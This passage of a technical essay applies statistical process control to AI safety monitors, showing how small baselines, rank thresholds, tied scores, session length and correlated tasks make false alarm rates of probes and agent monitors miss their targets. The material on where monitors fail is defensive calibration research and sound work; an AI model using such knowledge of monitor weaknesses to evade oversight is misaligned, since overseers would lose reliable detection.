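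The 400/(r − 1) rule makes the *average* chart behave well. In Quesenberry's simulation, 100 baseline samples of five gave a mean run length (ARL) of 381, close to the ideal 370. In 2015, *The Difficulty in Designing Shewhart X̄ and X Control Charts with Estimated Parameters*, by Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues, argued that this average hides the differences between practitioners. The paper measured those differences by the standard deviation of the conditional ARL across baseline samples. To keep that standard deviation small, Saleh and colleagues proposed 1,200 baseline samples of five, according to Jardim and colleagues. That is 6,000 measurements, twelve times as many as the rule requires. Saleh and colleagues concluded that no realistic baseline is large enough to give confidence that a chart's own ARL is close to the target.

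Jardim and colleagues calculated how high the false alarm rate can be for an unlucky user. They treated the mean as known and estimated only the standard deviation, which if anything understates the problem. The target was again 0.0027, with samples of five. With 20 baseline samples, one user in 20 has a false alarm rate above 0.00915, more than three times the target. With 100 samples, as the 400/(r − 1) rule recommends, one user in 20 has a rate above 0.00473. That rate corresponds to a conditional ARL of 211, although the design's average ARL is very close to its target. Even with 1,000 samples, one user in 20 has a rate above 0.00323, about 20% over the target.

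They also calculated how large a baseline must be for the conditional rate to stay within 10% of its target with 90% probability. Their formula gives about 2,200 samples of five, or 11,000 measurements. Other charts need baselines of similar size. Does and colleagues cite work that found standard deviation charts need several thousand measurements, where earlier advice had suggested several hundred. In the Weibull study, the average conditional ARL came close to its target only with baselines above 5,000.

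The recommended amount of data grew from about 100 measurements to over 10,000 because the requirement changed, not the mathematics of estimation. The earlier requirement was that charts be right on average, and the later one was that a particular chart be right with high probability, which is what the operator of one monitor needs.

A baseline of this size is also more feasible for an AI monitor than for a factory. A service with 2,000 sessions a day produces 6,000 scores in three days. It is harder to establish that the sessions were benign and that they resemble future traffic.

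### CUSUM and EWMA charts

A CUSUM adds up deviations from the estimated mean, so an error in that mean enters the sum at every step. If the developer has estimated the mean slightly too low, ordinary observations look slightly too high, and the chart responds as it would to a small real shift.

Gandy and Kvaløy's example is a CUSUM for normal observations with a known standard deviation of 1. The chart has an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 2.84, which give an ARL of 100 when the mean is known. They then estimated the mean from n past observations and plotted the distribution of the conditional ARL. The spread was still substantial at n = 1,000.

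An approximation due to David Siegmund shows how large it is. Does and colleagues describe the formula as accurate. If the estimated mean is off by e = μ̂ − μ, the conditional ARL is about

(exp(2ab) − 2ab − 1)/(2a²), with a = 0.5 + e and b = 2.84 + 1.166.

For e = 0 this gives 100, the target ARL. With 1,000 baseline observations, e lies within ±0.062 for 95% of baseline samples, and the conditional ARL ranges from about 75 to 134. For a Shewhart chart with the same target ARL and the same errors in the mean, the range is only 85 to 118. With 50 baseline observations, the CUSUM's range is about 32 to 413.

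In a second set of simulations Gandy and Kvaløy estimated the standard deviation as well. The charts reached the target ARL of 100 in only about half of the cases. With 50 baseline observations, more than 20% of the charts had an ARL below 50, so their operators would get false alarms at least twice as often as planned. (Their remedy, which widens the limit by an amount found through resampling the baseline, belongs to a later section.)

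A CUSUM can be more or less sensitive to estimation error than a Shewhart chart, depending on which parameter is misestimated. Does and colleagues describe a simulation study by Zwetsloot and Woodall in which estimation error made performance vary much more for the Shewhart chart than for the CUSUM or the EWMA. They also report a later comparison in which the CUSUM and EWMA were far more sensitive to errors in the mean, especially when designed for small shifts. These findings are compatible because a Shewhart limit sits far out in the tail, where a small error in the standard deviation changes the false alarm rate a lot, while a CUSUM or EWMA limit is more exposed to errors in the mean. A developer who wants to detect slow, slight changes in a stream of scores therefore needs a very precise estimate of its normal average. If the chart plots one summary a day, 1,000 baseline observations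 take nearly three years to collect.

Knoth concludes that much less baseline data is enough for EWMA charts that track the variance of small samples, where the normal variance is the only unknown. Knoth rejects the average ARL as misleading, and also rejects a guaranteed minimum for the conditional ARL because such guarantees are hard to explain to practitioners and widen the limits so much that detection slows down. Knoth instead proposes limiting the chance of a false alarm within the chart's planned life, for example to 25% over 1,000 observations, averaged over the uncertainty in the estimated baseline.

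Under this criterion the adjustments are modest. For a chart with λ = 0.1 and 50 baseline samples of five, the upper limit rises 4.5%, from 1.645 to 1.720 times the estimated variance. To detect small changes, Knoth recommends at least 50 baseline samples, and at one point at least 100. These 250 to 500 measurements are a small fraction of what Saleh and colleagues asked for. The adjustment does slow detection. With 50 baseline samples, the average time to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation increases from 38 observations to 85, although for a 50% rise it increases only from 8.1 to 9.5.

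The smaller baseline is adequate because the criterion controls only the average chance of a false alarm across baselines, and the chance for an individual chart can be far from that average. Knoth's tables include the plain Shewhart version of the chart, for which the chance given a particular baseline is easy to calculate. With 50 baseline samples and Knoth's adjusted limit, the average chance of a false alarm within 1,000 observations is 25%, as intended. But in the middle 90% of baseline samples, the chance for a particular chart ranges from about 4% to about 64%. In a plant with dozens of charts, each with its own baseline, about 25% of the charts can be expected to raise a false alarm in that period. The operator of a single chart may face a 64% chance and cannot tell this from the design.

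### Clustered false alarms in a clinical audit

There is less evidence from AI systems, but one recent experiment produced the pattern this theory predicts. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a procedure for auditing models that predict medical risk. The procedure includes a CUSUM for detecting growing unfairness between patients with commercial insurance and those who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. For each window of 1,200 patients, the monitor computes the gap between the groups' error rates and adds its deviation from the normal gap to the running sum, which makes it a process alarm in the sense used here.

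Roy and colleagues used synthetic data, so they knew exactly when the gap began to widen. They simulated 16 diseases with three random seeds each, for a total of 48 runs. The first eight windows of each run were the baseline. The next 12 were also normal, so any alarm in them was false. The shift began after those 12 windows. The limit was a multiple of the baseline standard deviation, with a floor of 0.15.

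| Limit, in baseline standard deviations | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Reported in-control ARL, in windows | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59 | 11 of 48 | 10 | 41 of 48 |
| 6 | 27 | 5 of 48 | 21 | 40 of 48 |
| 8 | 11 | 3 of 48 | 52 | 38 of 48 |

At the strictest setting, the reported ARL of 52 matches the total number of normal windows (48 runs × 12 windows = 576) divided by the 11 false alarms. This average describes none of the runs very well, because 45 runs had no false alarms and the other three had 11 in 36 windows, or about one every three windows. If each alarm had fallen in a random run, independently of the others, about ten of the 48 runs would have had at least one.

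At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. Any run that crosses the strictest limit also crosses the middle one, so the three runs with false alarms at the strictest setting also came from the first seed. Roy and colleagues conclude that the errors depend far more on which population was simulated than on the disease, and that a threshold tuned on one population will not transfer to another.

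An estimated baseline is a plausible cause of the false alarms. The gap had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across windows. If the windows are independent, the mean of eight has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the chart's allowance of 0.005. When the baseline mean is one standard error too low, the sum rises by about 0.013 per window on average even though nothing is wrong. Roy and colleagues point to the lower and more variable baseline means in the seed that produced the false alarms.

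The clustering does not prove that explanation, though. A CUSUM that has passed its limit tends to stay above it unless someone resets the sum, so a single excursion can count as several false alarms in a row, even with a perfect baseline. The simulated populations may also have differed in ways that more baseline windows would not have fixed. The experiment also used only three seeds. If runs with the same seed share much of their randomness, it is closer to three independent trials than to 48, and three is too few to estimate how often an operator would get a bad baseline.

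An experimenter could separate these causes by holding one simulated population fixed, drawing many baselines of eight windows from it, and running each resulting threshold on a long normal stream, resetting the sum after every alarm. Any differences in false alarm rate between thresholds would then come from the baselines, apart from chance variation, which longer streams would reduce. Repeating this with baselines of 80 windows would show how much of the clustering a larger baseline can remove.

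## How far a percentile threshold can miss its target

Developers of AI monitors often set the threshold at a high percentile of benign scores instead of assuming a normal distribution. Alfano and colleagues, for example, chose thresholds at which their cyber-misuse probe flagged at most 5% of the benign conversations in a validation set. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for a monitor that predicts when a group of AI agents will fail at its task. They converted each score to a percentile, took the highest percentile from each successful run, and set the threshold at a high quantile of those maxima, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

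If there is no drift and the scores are independent, the false alarm rate of a percentile threshold has an exact probability distribution, which is the same for every monitor with continuous scores.

### The Beta law

The alarm fires on any score above the r-th highest of m baseline scores. If the baseline scores are independent and come from the same continuous distribution as the benign scores in deployment, the false alarm rate p, conditional on the baseline sample, follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution.

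1. Give every score s a tail share, the probability that a new benign session scores above s. A score at the true 99th percentile has a tail share of 1%, and higher scores have smaller tail shares.
2. A random benign session has a tail share below 1% when it is among the top 1% of benign sessions, which happens 1% of the time. The same argument works for any other percentage, so tail shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution.
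3. The false alarm rate p is the tail share of the threshold. Since the threshold is the r-th highest baseline score, p is the r-th smallest of m independent uniform numbers.
4. That number is greater than x when fewer than r of the m numbers are at or below x. Each is at or below x with probability x, so P(p > x) is the chance of fewer than r successes in m trials with success probability x.

Differentiating that chance with respect to x and reversing the sign gives the density of p,

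m! / ((r − 1)! (m − r)!) · xʳ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵐ⁻ʳ,

which is the Beta(r, m − r + 1) density. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give essentially this proof. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies the result to activation probes that monitor AI agents.

The average of p is r/(m + 1). For a low target, its standard deviation is roughly 1/√r of that average, so the relative precision depends on r. A baseline of 500 sessions with the threshold at the fifth-highest score is therefore only about as informative as five observations, and the standard deviation of p is about 45% of its average.

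The law also requires that the monitor has not learned from the baseline sessions. A monitor trained to give those sessions low scores will usually score new benign sessions somewhat higher, so its false alarm rate will be higher than the law predicts. Zhang and colleagues drew the runs for their cutoff from the training partition of their data, so the law applies to their monitor only if it was not trained on those runs.

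### What the running example can expect

In the running example, m = 500 and r = 5, so p follows a Beta(5, 496) distribution. Its average is 5/501, almost exactly the 1% target, but its standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points. In the middle 90% of baseline samples, the true rate is between 0.39% and 1.82%, or 8 to 36 expected false alarms a day. The true rate has a 44% chance of exceeding 1% and about a 3% chance of exceeding 2%, or 40 expected false alarms a day.

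When the scores were normally distributed and the threshold was calculated from their estimated mean and standard deviation, the range for 500 sessions was narrower, 0.68% to 1.45%. Setting the threshold by rank would take about 1,900 sessions to be as precise.

The table gives the same calculation for other baselines, always with a 1% target. The daily numbers are expected false alarms among 2,000 benign sessions.

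| Baseline sessions (m) | Rank (r) | True rate, middle 90% | False alarms a day | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% | Average ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05% to 2.95% | 1 to 59 | 37% | infinite |
| 500 | 5 | 0.39% to 1.82% | 8 to 36 | 44% | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.54% to 1.57% | 11 to 31 | 46% | 111 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.84% to 1.17% | 17 to 23 | 49% | 101 |

The chance that the true rate exceeds 1% rises toward one half as the baseline grows. With a small baseline, the distribution of the true rate is lopsided, with many values somewhat below average and a few far above it. More data makes the distribution more symmetric. But it also makes large excesses less likely, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5% falls from 22% with 100 sessions to 7% with 1,000. A developer who wants the rate to stay below 1% with high probability has to choose a higher threshold, whatever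 the size of the baseline.

Some published baselines are smaller than any of these. Gao's four test settings had 372, 100, 69 and 23 independent benign cases for choosing thresholds. With 23 cases, a threshold set at the highest benign score gives an average false alarm rate of 4.2%, but one such baseline in 20 would give a rate above 12%.

The exact rank matters too. Someone who sets the threshold as low as possible while letting at most 1% of the baseline exceed it will choose the sixth-highest score, because five of the 500 scores are above it. The false alarm rate then averages 6/501, or 1.2%, and the chance that the actual rate exceeds 1% is 62%. By default, the widely used Python library NumPy puts the 99th percentile of 500 scores just above the sixth-highest. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for this by lowering the permitted share from α to α − (1 − α)/m. In the example that is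 0.8%, or four scores, so the threshold is again the fifth-highest score.

### The average run length

The average ARL, which is the mean of 1/p over baseline samples, follows from the Beta density. Dividing by x lowers one exponent by one, and the integral gives

E[1/p] = m/(r − 1).

In the running example, the average ARL is 500/4 = 125 sessions, even though the average false alarm rate is on target. A known false alarm rate of 1% would give an ARL of 100. A developer who wanted an average ARL of 100 would need r = 6, which raises the average false alarm rate to 1.2%.

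When the threshold is the highest baseline score, r − 1 is zero and the average ARL is infinite. The first t new sessions raise no alarm only if the highest of all m + t scores belongs to the baseline, which has probability m/(m + t). With 100 baseline sessions, the chance of no false alarm is one half after 100 new sessions and still 9% after 1,000. These probabilities shrink so slowly that their sum, which equals the average ARL, is infinite. Yet with the same 100 baseline sessions, the true false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%.

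### Unlucky baseline or changed traffic

A developer can also use this law to judge a false alarm count on new data. The number of false alarms among N new benign sessions varies both because the threshold may be off and because the sessions themselves vary, so it follows a beta-binomial distribution. In the running example, the first day's count has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 9.9, compared with 4.4 for a known rate of 1%. A first-day count of 35 would be strong evidence against a true rate of 1%, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average for an estimated threshold.

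The result that Alfano and colleagues report is well within this range. They used 3,846 benign validation conversations to set their 5% threshold, and the probe then flagged 5.44% of 3,454 benign test conversations. If conversations are independent, chance alone gives the test result a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so the excess is nothing unusual. (Their procedure adjusts two thresholds together, so the law is only approximate there.)

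Gao found a gap too large for this explanation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in tool results, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 baseline scores. The law predicts an average false alarm rate of about 5%, or 3.7 alarms in the 75 test cases, but there were 14. Gao calculates a 0.17% chance of 14 or more, even allowing for an unlucky baseline, and concludes that the test cases came from a different distribution than the baseline.

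### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which dates from the late 1990s, is a family of methods that turn the scores of any machine-learning model into predictions with a guaranteed error rate. Split (or inductive) conformal prediction, the variant closest to a percentile threshold, trains the model on one dataset and finds the cutoff using a separate one, the calibration set. For a monitor, the calibration set is the baseline sample and an error is a false alarm.

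*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) works out the conformal rule for a spam filter. The filter marks a message as spam if its score exceeds the k-th highest score among the m legitimate emails in the calibration set, where k is α(m + 1) rounded down. With 500 sessions and α = 1%, α(m + 1) is 5.01 and k is 5, so the developer in the running example is already using this rule.

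The usual guarantee is that a new benign session sets off an alarm with probability at most α. This holds if the session comes from the same source as the baseline, because its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores. It sets off an alarm only if its score is in the top k, which has probability k/(m + 1) ≤ α.

This probability is the average rate E[p(B)], and the rate of the threshold in use can differ from it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use the Beta law to show by how much in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. They note that with 1,600 calibration points and a 1% target, the true rate could still exceed 1.5%. Under the Beta law, the chance of this is about 3%.

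A guarantee on the average error rate can, in principle, hold even when the error rate is very high for some data sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example for *full* conformal prediction, a variant that has no separate calibration set and recomputes the scores for each new point. With their deliberately perverse scoring rule, nearly every new point counts as an error for a share of data sets close to α, yet the average error rate still meets the guarantee. A developer with a 1% target would have about a 1% chance of getting a monitor that flags almost everything. In 2022, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* noted that the split method was the only one with a known finite-sample guarantee conditional on the data set, which is a good reason to keep the baseline sessions out of training.

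Vovk calls the conditional property training-conditional validity. The simplest of the 2012 results says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the true error rate is at most

α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The formula is convenient but crude at low false alarm rates. For the running example with δ = 5%, it gives a limit of 6.5%. A sharper approximation that Vovk also mentions gives 3.3%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 1.8%, the upper end of the 90% range above. A developer who relied on the simple formula would greatly overestimate the uncertainty.

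Vovk tried the method on a dataset of 4,601 emails, using 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a target error rate of 5%. A prediction counted as an error if it excluded the email's true label (spam or legitimate). Over eight random splits, the error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%. The Beta law and the size of the test set imply a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so 7.7% is high. But the splits overlapped, and Vovk reports that other splits usually gave fewer errors.

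Bates and colleagues repeatedly split real data sets to imitate different practitioners, aiming to keep false alarms to at most 20% of flagged items. On credit card transactions, the average share was 19.1%, but a tenth of the simulated practitioners had a share of 22.8% or more. On mammography data, the average was 18.7%, and a tenth had 28.6% or more.

The shared baseline does more damage when a developer combines many sessions into a process alarm. One way to do this is to convert each score into a p-value, the share of baseline scores at least as high (counting the new score itself as one of them), and combine the day's p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. The method assumes independent p-values, but every p-value here depends on the same baseline. Bates and colleagues prove that, for large samples, a test with a nominal false alarm rate α has an actual average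 rate of

1 − Φ(z/√(1 + γ)),

where z is the normal cutoff for α and γ is the number of new sessions divided by the number in the baseline. With 2,000 sessions a day and a baseline of 500, γ is 4, and a daily test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an average rate of 23%. For the unluckiest tenth of baselines, the rate is 82% or more. An error in the baseline pushes all 2,000 p-values in the same direction, so it accumulates over the day while the ordinary variation between sessions largely cancels out.

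### Tied and whole-number scores

Many language-model monitors return whole numbers, so their scores often tie. Gao and Angelopoulos and colleagues agree that, as long as the alarm fires only when a score is strictly above the threshold, ties can only make the Beta law cautious, meaning that the actual false alarm rate tends to be lower than the law predicts.

Suppose a monitor returns whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and 0.3% of benign sessions score 10, 0.5% score 9 and 2.2% score 8. The developer can have a false alarm rate of 0.3%, 0.8% or 3.0%, but nothing in between. If many developers each aim for a 1% rate by setting the threshold at the fifth-highest of 500 baseline scores, the threshold will be 8 for about 63% of them and 9 for most of the others. When only scores above the threshold raise an alarm, these two groups have false alarm rates of 0.8% and 0.3%, and the average over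 all developers is about 0.6%. Because this is below the 1% target, the monitors miss more detections on average than they would at a 1% rate.

Writing "at or above" instead of "above" is a much worse mistake. The 63% of developers whose threshold is 8 would then flag every session that scores 8, and their false alarm rate would be 3.0%, or 60 a day. With continuous scores, the same mistake would hardly matter. Gao's records first used "at or above", but Gao corrected this before submission, and no test decision changed.

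Alfano and colleagues found the same gaps with language-model classifiers that score from 0 to 100, where moving down to the next possible threshold could push the false alarm rate over its target. A finer scale helps only if the model uses the extra values, and a model that mostly outputs 0, 5 or 10 still produces ties.

In theory, breaking ties at random removes the problem. In the example, flagging every 9 and 10 and a randomly chosen one in eleven of the 8s gives a rate of exactly 1%. But the monitor could then treat two identical sessions differently, which is hard to defend to a customer whose session it blocked. Averaging several runs of the monitor on each session is easier to justify but takes more computation.

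### Fitting a curve to the tail

Fitting a curve to the scores uses more of the information in the baseline than counting ranks does. *Nonparametric control of the conditional performance in statistical process monitoring* (Goedhart, Schoonhoven and Does, 2020) describes the trade-off by splitting the total error into stochastic error and model error. Stochastic error comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows, while model error comes from assuming the wrong distribution. Rank methods have no model error but more stochastic error than fitted curves.

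Model error can easily be larger than sampling error. Suppose benign scores follow an exponential distribution, but the developer fits a normal curve to set a 1% false alarm rate. The threshold is then 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, and the true false alarm rate is 3.6%. With ten thousand baseline sessions, the rate would still be about 3.6%, because more data reduces only the sampling error.

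The choice of scale also matters when a threshold comes from a fitted normal curve. Alfano and colleagues' probe computes an unbounded number and then converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Normal curves fitted on the two scales would generally lead to different thresholds and different alarms. A rank threshold raises the same alarms on both scales because the fifth-highest session is the same.

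A more careful approach fits a curve only to the highest scores. Say the developer takes the top 50 of the 500 scores and assumes that the amounts by which they exceed the 51st follow an exponential distribution. If that assumption holds, the false alarm rate at a 1% target is typically off by about 35% of its value, compared with 44% for counting ranks. That gain is modest, and the method is mainly useful for lower targets. At a 0.1% target, 500 scores are too few for counting ranks, because even a threshold at the highest score gives an average false alarm rate of 0.2%. The fitted curve can still give a threshold, though the true rate is typically off by a factor of about two in either direction.

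But the curve is least reliable where it is most useful. Suppose the true tail is somewhat heavier than exponential (a generalised Pareto distribution with shape 0.25, for readers who know it). Even with unlimited data above the same cutoff, fitting an exponential curve gives these results:

| Target false alarm rate | True rate with the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.24% |
| 0.01% | 0.084% |

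The error is negligible at 1%, where the baseline has scores on both sides of the threshold, but more than eightfold at 0.01%. Fitting the shape of the tail as well would reduce this model error, but it would add another parameter to estimate from the same 50 scores.

Gao's procedure doesn't extrapolate. If the baseline is too small to support a threshold at the target rate, it sets none and the monitor abstains. That seems right for a target far beyond the data, because the developer can't check the curve there. Distinguishing a false alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.24% takes roughly 10,000 fresh benign sessions, which would produce about 10 false alarms at the first rate and 24 at the second. With that many sessions, the developer could set the threshold at the tenth-highest score without extrapolating.

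## What counts as one observation

The Beta law gives the false alarm rate for one new score, given a baseline of independent scores. To apply it, a developer has to decide what one score represents. The alarm unit is the observation over which alarms are counted, such as a token, an action, a session, a task or a week. If the developer chooses the wrong unit, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per action may flag 18% of benign sessions, and a baseline of 500 sessions may be equivalent to only 50 independent ones.

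A sensible unit is whatever a person has to check each time an alarm goes off. In the running example, reviewers read the whole session no matter how many of its actions looked suspicious, so the unit is the session. If each alarm paused the agent and asked the user for permission, the unit would be the action. Gao treats ten attempts at the same task as one unit, to represent a system that retries tasks and could raise a false alarm on any attempt.

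### Many chances of an alarm in one session

Suppose the monitor scores each action separately and a session has n actions. If each benign action has an independent chance p of scoring above the threshold, the earlier formula for a false alarm within T observations gives the session's false alarm rate, with n in place of T:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that at p = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% for five actions, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. In the running example, if a developer let 1% of benign *actions* score above τ and each session had 20 actions, 18% of benign sessions would raise a false alarm. Reviewers would get 364 flagged sessions a day instead of the 20 they expected.

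Actions in one session are rarely independent, because they share a user, a task and a codebase. Without an assumption about dependence, the session's false alarm rate can be anywhere from p to the smaller of 1 and np. It equals p if a session's actions always score above the threshold together, and np if at most one action per session ever does. In the example, the 400 high-scoring actions expected each day could fall in anywhere from 20 to 400 sessions.

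One safe correction is to divide the target false-alarm rate for a session by the number of actions in the session. With 20 actions per session, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per action keeps the session rate at or below 1%, however the actions' scores depend on each other. But if the actions in a session score alike, the session rate may be as low as 0.05%, and the monitor will miss harmful sessions that a lower threshold would have caught.

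### Calibrating on the session's highest score

A session sets off an alarm exactly when its highest action score is above τ. The developer can therefore record the highest score in each of the 500 baseline sessions and set τ at the fifth-highest of those maxima. If the sessions are independent, the Beta law then applies to the maxima, even when scores within a session are dependent. Gao calibrates this way, and Alfano and colleagues also set their thresholds on whole conversations.

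A plain maximum works less well if normal scores change in the course of a session. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for robot arms, whose normal risk scores differ between phases such as moving freely and grasping. With a single threshold, the phase with the highest normal scores would set the limit for all the others. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of threshold that vary over the run. The simpler kind takes a separate percentile at each point, which controls false alarms at that point but not over the whole run. The other kind uses about 30% of the successful calibration runs to estimate the average score μⱼ and its spread mⱼ at each point j. For each remaining run, it computes

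R = the largest value of (sⱼ − μⱼ)/mⱼ over the run.

The threshold at point j is μⱼ + q·mⱼ, where q is a high percentile of R. Each run contributes one value of R, so the run is the alarm unit.

On one robot policy, the whole-run method had a balanced accuracy of 74%, against 62% for separate percentiles. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Separate percentiles gave earlier warnings, on average 15% of the way through a failed run instead of 45%, as expected from lower thresholds.

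Combining monitors can also make false alarms more likely. Liu and colleagues raise an alarm if either of two monitors does, so if each has a false alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate can be up to 2α. In one test where each monitor had a nominal false alarm rate of 15%, the two raised false alarms on 14 and 13 of 75 successful runs, and at least one did so on 21 (28%). A developer can avoid this increase by rescaling the monitors' scores to be comparable and calibrating the threshold on the highest one.

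Calibrating on maxima doesn't help if deployed sessions are longer than baseline ones. Suppose baseline sessions have 20 actions and the threshold gives a 1% false alarm rate per session. If actions are independent, a benign session of 60 actions has a 3% chance of a false alarm, and one of 200 actions has a 9.6% chance. A new model that works three times as long on each task would raise the daily false alarms from 20 to 59, even if no single action looked more suspicious than before. Dependence between actions would make the increase smaller. Liu and colleagues' thresholds have this weakness too, because the last threshold stays in force when a run exceeds the reference length.

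The obvious fix is to include enough long sessions in the baseline. If they are too scarce, the developer can apply the threshold to each block of 20 actions instead of to the whole session. As long as late blocks score like early ones, the number of false alarms then grows predictably, in proportion to the work the agents do. A separate threshold for long sessions is harder to apply because a session's final length is unknown while it is running, so the threshold would have to rise as the session gets longer.

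### 500 sessions from 50 task templates

Evaluation sets often contain many variations on a few tasks. Suppose the 500 baseline sessions in the running example come from 50 task templates, ten from each, while deployed sessions cover a much wider range of tasks of the same general kind.

In the worst case, all ten sessions from a template get nearly the same score. The ten highest scores then all come from one template, so the fifth-highest is about the same as that template's top score. The developer has in effect set the threshold at the highest of 50 independent scores, and the false alarm rate follows a Beta(1, 50) distribution instead of Beta(5, 496).

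| Source of the 500 sessions | Average false alarm rate | Middle 90% | False alarms a day | Chance that the rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 unrelated tasks | 1.0% | 0.39% to 1.82% | 8 to 36 | 3% |
| 50 templates with identical scores within each | 2.0% | 0.10% to 5.8% | 2 to 116 | 36% |

The average rate doubles, and the range becomes so wide that the threshold says little about the reviewers' workload.

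Real templates will be somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two sessions from the same template in whether they score above the threshold. With ten sessions per template, the number of baseline sessions above the threshold has 1 + 9ρ times the variance it would have if the sessions were independent. At ρ = 0.2 that factor is 2.8, so the 500 sessions are about as informative as 179 independent ones, and the typical error in the false alarm rate grows from 0.44 to about 0.74 percentage points. The correlation between the scores themselves isn't a good substitute for ρ, because a template can produce similar ordinary scores and unrelated extreme ones, or the reverse.

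With so few sessions above the threshold, ρ is hard to estimate, but the developer can avoid needing it by treating the template as the unit. If τ is the highest of all 500 scores, a new template with ten sessions has a 1/51 chance, on average, of producing any alarm. The false alarm rate per session is then between 0.2% and 2%. Even this threshold, the highest the baseline can supply, doesn't ensure an average rate of 1%, which would take at least 99 templates. Gao also counts only independent cases and requires 95% confidence that the rate is within its limit, which takes 29 cases for a limit of 10% and 59 for a limit of 5%. The 50 templates would therefore be enough for the 10% limit but not the 5% limit.

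More sessions from the same templates would help very little. If the developer can score and check only 500 sessions, 500 templates with one session each are much better than 50 templates with ten each. Sampling by user requires the same care, because a few heavy users can supply most of the sessions in a log.

### Baselines collected over time

Sessions from the same day or week can also resemble each other, for instance because of an outage, a popular new tool or a deadline that many users share. A baseline from a single week contains one observation of anything that varies from week to week. Spreading the same 500 sessions over 50 days takes no more review time and captures more of this variation.

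Statisticians call the correlation between successive observations autocorrelation. The usual simple model is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1),

Xₜ − μ = φ(Xₜ₋₁ − μ) + noise,

where φ is the correlation between neighbouring observations. The variance of a sample mean then no longer falls as σ²/n, as *Mathematical and Algorithmic Advances in Machine Learning for Statistical Process Control* points out. For a long series, it is larger by a factor of about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5, 500 observations estimate the mean about as well as 167 independent ones. With φ = 0.9, they are worth only about 26.

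Autocorrelation can also distort the estimated spread. Charts for single measurements often estimate σ from moving ranges, the differences between neighbouring observations. In *The effect of autocorrelation on the retrospective X-chart*, Maragah and Woodall showed that positive autocorrelation then causes more false alarms, while negative autocorrelation can make the limits so wide that the chart misses real shifts. Positively correlated neighbours are close together, so the process looks steadier than it is. In a large sample with φ = 0.5, the estimate of σ is about 29% too low. A nominal three-sigma limit is then only 2.12 true standard deviations from the mean, which raises the false alarm rate from 0.27% to 3.4%.

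Autocorrelation causes a further problem for charts that accumulate evidence, because it produces runs of high values that look like a lasting shift. *The CHEWMA Chart*, a paper on monitoring the climate around cultural heritage, describes EWMA and CUSUM charts as particularly sensitive for this reason. For an EWMA with λ = 0.25 and φ = 0.5, the plotted average has 2.2 times the variance that the standard formula gives. Even if the developer knows μ and σ exactly, the average lies outside its three-sigma band 4.3% of the time. The rate for a Shewhart chart would still be 0.27% per observation, although its false alarms would cluster. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found the EWMA's ability to detect shifts quite robust to correlation, but a chart can detect shifts well and still raise more false alarms.

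One standard remedy for autocorrelation is to fit a time series model and chart the residuals, the differences between the observations and the model's predictions. The other is to chart the observations themselves with limits that allow for the autocorrelation. *Phase I control chart for individual autocorrelated data* (2023) compared the two in simulations with a 10% target for the chance of any false alarm in the baseline. The residual chart's false alarm probability stayed close to the target when the model was right, but moved away from it when the data followed a different kind of process from the one assumed. In that case, the chart with adjusted limits remained close to the target.

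Both remedies also require the developer to estimate the autocorrelation, so they still need a large baseline. *The effect of Phase I sample size on the run length performance* (Koksal, Kantar and colleagues, 2008) studied four charts for autocorrelated data and found that baseline size significantly affected all of them. These methods suit process alarms, such as a chart of daily average scores. For an item threshold, collecting the baseline from more days, users and tasks is simpler.

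### Whole trajectories in ConfGuard

An experiment shows how much the choice of unit can matter when a monitor's own alarms affect its later scores. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that plans maintenance from predictions of how long a machine will last. The main tests used simulated jet engines. Each prediction comes from a window of 30 operating cycles, and the monitor compares it with the last k predictions it accepted for that engine. Remaining life can't go up or fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. If a prediction breaks these rules by more than a threshold, the monitor passes the decision to a human.

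The window scores are far from independent because consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles. The monitor also leaves rejected predictions out of the engine's history, so after one rejection it compares the next windows with an outdated history and may reject those too.

Arunkumar and colleagues aimed to escalate at most 5% of clean windows. They first set thresholds from percentiles of 1,745 window scores, which came from only ten engines. They then multiplied these thresholds by a factor λ of at least 1 and ran the complete monitor over each of m whole clean trajectories, recording the share Lᵢ(λ) of windows it escalated on engine i. They chose the smallest λ for which

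(L₁(λ) + … + Lₘ(λ) + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ 5%.

(Since a larger λ doesn't always mean fewer escalations, Lᵢ(λ) is actually the worst share at λ or any larger value.) The extra 1 allows for a new engine on which the monitor escalates every window. With m = 50, the average share on the calibration engines can be at most 3.1%. Arunkumar and colleagues split 100 test engines into halves and used each half to choose λ for the other.

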